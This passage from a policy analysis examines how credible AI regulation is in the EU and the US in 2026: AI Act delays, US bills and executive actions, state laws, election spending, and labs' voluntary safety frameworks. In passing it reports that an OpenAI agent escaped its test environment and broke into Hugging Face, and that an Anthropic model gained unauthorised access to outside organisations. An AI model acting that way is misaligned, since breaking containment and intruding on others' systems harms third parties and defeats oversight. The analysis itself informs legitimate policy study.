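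A cautious firm therefore had good reason to keep preparing until quite late. When the date moved, it had spent 10 on work that would cost a rival that waited the equivalent of 8.8. The loss is a small 1.2 if the work keeps its value, but it grows to 5.6 if new technical standards later force the firm to redo half the work. Keeping the original date wouldn't have prevented most of that larger loss, because it comes from the missing standards.

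### What moved and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where firms test new AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
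| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The long delays apply only to rules on how companies use AI in sensitive areas. Frontier developers kept the duties they already had. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The main delay could therefore affect frontier training only indirectly, by changing what developers expect of other EU deadlines.

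The regulation tightened supervision of these companies in one respect. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, wider authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If a frontier developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office will generally supervise that tool, although the high-risk duties for it don't start until December 2027.

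### The case for more time

Legislators explained the postponement in the regulation's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They wrote that the technical standards, official guidance and national enforcement authorities were all behind schedule, and that keeping the August 2026 date risked adding compliance costs that outweighed the benefits of keeping it.

The standards matter because the Act requires providers to manage risks and use suitable data without specifying what is enough. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Without a standard, the firm has to interpret the law itself, and a regulator may later disagree. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that the standards were meant to give organisations "a very clear list" of how to comply. In late July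 2026, the standards bodies were still working on them.

The Commission asked the standards bodies for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was a year before the EU adopted the Act and more than three years before the high-risk rules were due to apply, but the standards were still late. The firms waiting for them were not to blame for the delay, and most could do little to shorten it.

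The unready national authorities are a weaker excuse, because the member states were responsible for setting them up, and their ministers then voted in the Council for more time. A firm can reasonably take a government's failure to set up its regulator as a sign of how much that government wants the rule, even though nothing suggests that European governments stalled on purpose to create an excuse for delay.

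The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are fairer to firms that plan ahead and harder to manipulate. Companies' experts help write technical standards, so making the law wait for them would have given an industry that disliked the law a reason to delay the standards. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné described a similar problem with governments that wait for an industry to be ready.

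The disadvantage is that the standards might not be ready by the new date, which would leave the EU in the same position as in November 2025.

### The critics' case

Critics of the postponement say lobbying caused it. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposal with what technology companies had asked for. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after the standards were published. CCIA, another trade association, wanted a similar delay for the Act in general. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act, and warned that Europe might otherwise fall behind in the AI race.

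The groups also found that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to Soares. These figures apparently cover meetings on every subject, because EEB's *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026), from a network of environmental groups, gives what seem to be the same numbers for meetings of Commissioners' staff in general: 40 percent with companies, 29 percent with business associations and 16 percent with NGOs.

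Corporate Europe Observatory later counted the meetings of the 13 Commissioners involved in simplifying EU law, which included the AI changes. In 2025, 84 percent of those meetings were with business groups and 7.8 percent were with civil society, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). The Commission also held 22 "Reality Checks", closed workshops on which rules to simplify, where businesses made up 79 percent of participants on average. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares about one consultation on AI with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry.

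These figures show who had access but not what it achieved. The Good Lobby itself says such an imbalance is not unusual in EU policymaking. If business usually dominates the meetings, the imbalance can't by itself explain why the Commission refused a delay in July and proposed one in November. Lobbying did intensify over the period. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, and that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, often about AI.

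Meta and DigitalEurope got less than they asked for. Meta wanted a pause in the whole Act, but the duties for general-purpose models, which affect Meta directly, were not postponed. DigitalEurope wanted a guaranteed year between the publication of the standards and the start of the rules. The final law does not guarantee this, and the standards would have had to be published by 2 December 2026 to leave a full year. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the public register of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed only to end registration for systems that their own providers judged not to be high-risk, but the final law kept that duty in a simpler form.

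The EU delayed the rules that lacked standards and left most of the others unchanged. Lobbying alone would probably have produced a wider delay that benefited the largest AI companies more. Without lobbying, the EU might have responded to the late standards with a narrower delay, or refused to propose anything until the last moment. Most likely, lobbyists used the missing standards as an argument that even supporters of the Act found hard to answer.

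Some of the changes went beyond delaying the rules. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" for AI in products, so fewer systems count as high-risk. They also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Machinery makers that had waited therefore faced a different legal route as well as a new date. For stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, the duties are the same as before, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, so banks that had waited gained only more time.

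### How firms responded

Banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). A bank that had finished its preparations would have gained little from extra time, so the welcome suggests that many still had work to do or wanted to see the standards first. This is weak evidence, because firms seldom object publicly to a later deadline. An objection from a firm that had prepared, like Volvo's complaint about the relaxed carbon dioxide limit, would be better evidence of who lost from the delay.

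Suppliers to these firms have said more. TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, by an executive at the AI hardware company SambaNova, argues that banks and insurers were already moving toward what the Act requires. It gives no figures on compliance, and its main example is of institutions running AI models on their own machines. That may keep customer data safe, but it doesn't show that a credit-scoring model treats applicants fairly. In ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*, an executive at the security company Check Point welcomed clearer rules, and one at the data company Informatica urged customers to keep investing in governance. Both companies sell products to firms concerned about these issues.

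The best measure of the postponement's effect would be what firms spent on compliance. A survey could compare the same companies' budgets for high-risk compliance before the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and after July 2026. If it covered only the period from summer 2026, it would miss any firm that slowed down right after the proposal. It should also cover spending on the transparency rules, whose start date mostly did not change. If spending on both fell, the cause was probably something other than the postponement. The survey would have to separate paused projects from cancelled ones, because a paused project might still be finished by December 2027.

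One encouraging sign comes from the transparency rules, which stayed on schedule. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content by the time the rules started, Help Net Security reported. Signing a code takes little effort, and some organisations may have signed for the publicity, but firms did at least organise around a date they expected to hold.

### The first enforcement

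The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

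The second set gives some evidence of how companies behave when a duty applies but nobody can yet enforce it. Providers had owed these summaries since August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for a year. More than 30 companies had neither published nor talked to the regulator by the end of that year. Some may have been within the law, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The count would also be more informative alongside the number of providers that did publish. Even so, it is large enough to suggest that a grace period without enforcement does little to make reluctant firms comply.

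The safety requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is roughly what a believable regulatory threat should look like to a developer, because the regulator noticed the incidents and followed its first request with one backed by legal powers.

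A request is a mild step, but if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments for that purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can then demand changes, impose fines or, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A fine of that size would hurt, but in the race model a fine changes how fast developers move only if it is large compared with the prize, and these companies are competing for far more than €600 million.

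Withdrawing a model would cost a developer much more. The threat is also more credible than the EPA's threat to carmakers was, because the AI Office can fine a company first and can remove one model without stopping the whole industry.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. One likely obstacle is that the Act applies to models that companies put on the market, and the OpenAI agent was being tested. If the AI Office has no authority over what developers do with models before release, it can't regulate much of the competition among frontier developers, and changing the Act's dates wouldn't fix that.

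### Will December 2027 hold?

The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, then withdrew the AI liability directive, and in November proposed a pause after all. This reversal makes its next denial less believable, so a firm told in 2027 that the high-risk date is final should give the statement little weight.

The EU's actions are better evidence of whether it will delay more rules than its spokespeople's promises. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on the transparency rules on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those rules applied. It could easily have used the late guidelines to justify another delay, but the rules started on time, except that existing systems got four more months to comply with one duty. Enforcement against model providers also began on schedule, despite pressure from the US government and the companies concerned.

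Even a regulator determined to enforce the rules might have postponed them for lack of standards, though the national authorities' unreadiness is harder to excuse. Overall, the EU looks more like a government that postpones rules it can't yet apply than one that never means to apply them. That should leave firms fairly confident that the high-risk rules will eventually take effect, but less sure exactly when.

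The Commission must publish guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before those rules apply. Its guidance on how providers should monitor stand-alone systems after sale isn't due until 2 September, three months before the December deadline for those systems. Even if that guidance arrives on schedule, providers will have little time to use it.

The legislative calendar also helps firms judge whether the December 2027 deadline will hold. Postponing the rules again would require another law, and the last one took just over eight months even on a fast track. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027. If it hasn't done so by then, firms will have more reason to take the December deadline seriously. But even without a new law, national authorities could enforce the rules slowly after that date, as South Korea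 is doing.

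## How believable is the threat of regulation in the United States?

Congress hasn't passed a safety law for frontier AI developers, so the only fixed dates they face come from the states. The federal threat consists of bills that may never pass and powers that officials can use without warning. In Europe, by contrast, a company that sells hiring software can look up the date on which the high-risk rules start, even if it doubts that date.

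### Federal plans since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, but the attempt failed because of opposition within their own party, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation in March 2026, but a week later Washington had "no roadmap on how to get there", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

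On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal safety rules for the most powerful AI systems and overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), as many as eight committees would have had to consider the bill if it had stayed whole, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

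The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The threat of suspension would restrain a race much more than a modest fine would, but developers have to weigh it by the chance that the bill becomes law.

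The president took a softer approach. In May the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Segerson and Miceli modelled this bargain, in which firms accept a voluntary arrangement because they fear a compulsory one.

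Trump postponed the order that month and signed a lighter version on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). If a model stays competitive for six months, a 90-day review takes up half of that time and a 30-day review a sixth, so the shorter period may have made companies more willing to take part. They can still refuse, because the order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

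For a few days in September, a binding law looked more likely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Trump replied that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

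On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

### The accord and the blocked bill

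On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and each company promises four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
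- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it sets no penalty for companies that break their promises and no deadline for keeping them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Gan expects no slowdown from the accord.

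The signatories left room for a law, writing that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording is too vague to plan around. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", so even the people involved disagreed about whether more would follow.

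The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). American drug companies faced the same legal obstacle in 1993 when they tried to limit their price increases together. A law would avoid this problem because it would bind the companies to the same limit without requiring an agreement among them.

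On the day of the accord, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that, according to Warner's office, the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill therefore failed that day without a Senate vote.

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so he may have objected to Warner's text more than to regulation itself. But those talks had stalled too. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

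### Two models withdrawn without notice

In 2026, executive action posed a greater threat to AI developers than the bills in Congress did. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic abruptly disabled both. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

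In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as the first major use of export controls against AI models themselves. The government had previously aimed these controls at chips and other hardware.

Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI received a request. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

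The Commerce Department could pull two of one company's models from the market while its rivals kept selling theirs, whereas the EPA could hardly shut down the car industry in the 1970s. The department has also shown that it will use this power, which makes the threat more credible than any official's statement could.

### Planning for a rule and planning for a surprise

A credible threat doesn't necessarily make developers more careful. Suppose precautions cost a developer 10, and a government order to withdraw its model would cost it 100. If the chance of such an order is 20 percent without precautions, the expected loss is 20. The precautions are worthwhile only if they reduce that chance to below 10 percent.

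| What the developer knows | Chance of withdrawal without precautions | Chance with precautions | Value of precautions | Worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear published criteria | 20% | 2% | 18 | Yes |
| No idea what prompts an order | 20% | 15% | 5 | No |

The careless developer has equally good reason to fear the government in both cases. But if it doesn't know what officials object to, it may be better off spending the money on something other than precautions. For example, if spending 4 on good relations with the White House cut the chance of an order from 20 to 12 percent, the developer would save 8 on average, which is a better return than it would get from the precautions.

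It is hard to tell what developers learned from the events of June. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department never explained the controls. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk months earlier, so a rival might conclude that Anthropic's real mistake was to quarrel with the administration.

The government's treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against that reading. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, primarily to Republican campaigns. The government still asked OpenAI to hold back its model, so the models' abilities probably mattered too. But outsiders can't tell why OpenAI received the milder treatment.

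If a government postpones a rule with a set date, a developer can prepare later and save a little money, or finish a product early enough to qualify for a legacy exemption. It can do neither with a power that officials may use at any time without notice. In the earlier example, preparing 16 months later saved a firm 1.2, but under such a power the firm would be at risk for all 16 months.

A published rule lets a developer prepare for specific requirements. A company that knows it will need an outside audit in 2028 can hire staff, keep records and design its tests accordingly. A company that fears a sudden order can only make itself more flexible, for example by releasing a model in stages, keeping an older one available as a replacement or promising less to foreign customers. These measures limit its losses, but they don't necessarily make the model safer.

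The June controls also restricted who could use the AI models, which limits release much more than research. A developer worried about similar controls in the future could keep a powerful model inside the company for longer and use it to build the next one. Based on the models of racing, this would likely do little to slow the competition.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing models before release, which could have made the government's demands more predictable. On 4 August they presented the framework to developers at the White House but decided not to publish it. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

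The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified.

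Smaller developers complained that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that various smaller companies also attended the meeting, so perhaps they were kept out of only part of it.

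The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That could help their developers catch up, because they can release models without waiting for a review. But customers may prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved", and some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model for review. A small company in this position can't tell whether the framework helps or hurts it, so it can't prepare for it.

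People who disagree about regulation made similar criticisms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules".

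Secrecy may also weaken the companies' case against a law. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary restraint prevents a campaign for regulation because citizens can see the restraint. But the public can't check which AI models the government has tested or whether it found problems, so people have less reason to accept testing as a substitute for a law.

The review could make some models worse. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models when they were nearly ready to launch, and to limit their own employees' access during the review. If developers can't improve a model while they wait, they face the problem that Qi found with compulsory waiting periods. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 eased that problem but gave testers less time to find dangerous faults.

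### State laws and the California lawsuit

State laws set compliance dates for AI developers, which Congress has not done. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
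| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Illinois law turns one of the accord's promises, an outside audit, into a legal requirement with a set date. But the penalties are small relative to the companies' size. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A fine that small has no effect in the race model. The laws' disclosure requirements may matter more, because customers, journalists and courts can act on the incidents developers report.

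So far, developers would have been unwise to ignore the state laws in the hope that the federal government would override them. The moratorium failed, the December order repealed nothing, and the House has not voted on the three-year ban. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* advises companies to continue their state compliance work rather than wait for federal preemption.

Colorado is the main example of a state that has put off its own rules. Its AI Act of 2024 covers companies that build or use AI for important decisions such as hiring, and was due to apply in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the date to the end of June 2026. According to The National Law Review, companies now have to plan for 1 January 2027, when Colorado's law on automated decision-making takes effect. A Colorado employer has good reason to doubt that date more than a New York developer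 doubts the RAISE Act's. As in the EU, however, the delays mostly affected companies that use AI in sensitive decisions rather than those competing at the frontier.

States can also sue. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the summer's attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). A lawsuit concerns what a company has already done, so a developer can't escape it by finishing before some future date. This makes it similar to the tax on past pollution in Segerson and Wu's river model. If the state wins, other developers will have a reason to be careful even if every pending bill fails. But the case has barely begun, and nobody knows which safeguards a court will consider adequate.

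### Election money for and against regulation

Companies can also try to influence whether a federal law passes by helping to elect the legislators who would vote on it. Two political funding networks with ties to AI companies spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | Aim | Backers | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
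|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter rules | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and other technology investors and executives | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections.

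The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI law. He ran for Congress and lost a Democratic primary in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge put the total at $21.3 million, more than 40% of what the networks spent on all primaries.

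His defeat may have warned other politicians against writing AI laws, but it also lost the industry support. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million. Industry spending also failed to win over some politicians. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

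These sums are small compared with what a company could lose from regulation. Suppose a company is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, and a safety law would reduce the company's value by 1 percent, or $14 billion. Spending $54 million to oppose the law would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of passage by 0.4 percentage points.

Anthropic's support for the side that favours regulation resembles GM's defence of the 1975 emission deadline and DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. A developer that already spends heavily on safety loses less from a strict rule than its rivals do. Such a developer may also sincerely want the rule, so its donations don't reveal its motive.

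### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January 2027, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026).

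The new majorities make a federal ban on state rules much less likely, which makes the dates in New York and Illinois more believable. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, those duties would cover some of the research in which developers compete. But Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes, and a stricter bill is a less believable threat if it loses the votes it needs to pass.

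Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Trump is president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that he would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, but they would probably have to settle for narrower rules.

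Congressional oversight will come sooner. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas and make executives testify. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies can ignore the request for now, but refusing then could lead to a subpoena and a public hearing.

The National Law Review predicts that comprehensive federal legislation will not pass unless there is a major AI incident. If so, the chance of a federal rule depends partly on the least careful developer, because an accident at one company could lead to regulation of all of them, including those that prevented accidents of their own.

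## Do AI developers' voluntary commitments follow the threat of regulation?

Without a federal safety law, much of the restraint on frontier developers in the United States comes from their own promises. If companies make those promises to head off regulation, how much they promise should rise and fall with the likelihood of regulation. Lyon and Maxwell's model allows for exceptions at intermediate levels of threat, but a company that faces almost no threat should promise almost nothing.

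AI developers have left a good record for checking whether their voluntary commitments follow the threat of regulation. Since 2023 they have made pledges to governments and published safety frameworks, which they have revised repeatedly. Each framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders probe their models for flaws and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they evidently thought regulation was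 possible.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

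A company could score low without breaking its word, because most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and some of the firms that scored zero on model weights largely don't develop models. A high-scoring company might have tested its models even without the pledge, so its score doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. This fits the prediction, since they would have the most to fear from a law on advanced models, but the public also watches them most closely.

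At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below it. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had not published the framework they had promised, including all three Chinese ones. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Mistral, which had asked the EU to pause the AI Act, had published nothing.

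The frameworks that did appear commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so stronger commitments seem possible. But some of the best commitments came from companies that are not at the frontier and may never have to act on them.

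### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

This promise always had an exception, and Anthropic later broadened it, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic made the change a month before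 Trump's election, while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, so a fading threat of federal rules doesn't easily explain it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

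Anthropic thus links its weaker promise to the absence of regulation, but its explanation is closer to the models of racing than to the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation. It said it relaxed the promise because nothing was holding its rivals back. Under the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation, a company promises restraint to keep rules away and relaxes because the threat of rules has faded. Anthropic, however, helped to fund candidates who wanted stricter rules in the same year that it relaxed its promise.

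In the earlier race between two developers, going slowly alone is expensive, but promising to go slowly only if the rival does too costs nothing when the rival goes fast. Anthropic's policy now contains several conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
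- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

A rule requiring every developer to prove that its models are safe enough could meet the condition for Anthropic's stricter promise to match competitors. Postponing the rule would then also delay when that promise takes effect.

According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite mainly weakened promises about the future. It didn't lower any safeguard already in place. For instance, Anthropic's promise of security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might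 then have had to pause. The company in Figueroa and colleagues' model has a similar reason not to look for harm.

Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise still had some value, because breaking it would have caused a scandal. If Anthropic instead admits to high risk in a report and then justifies releasing the model, there probably won't be one.

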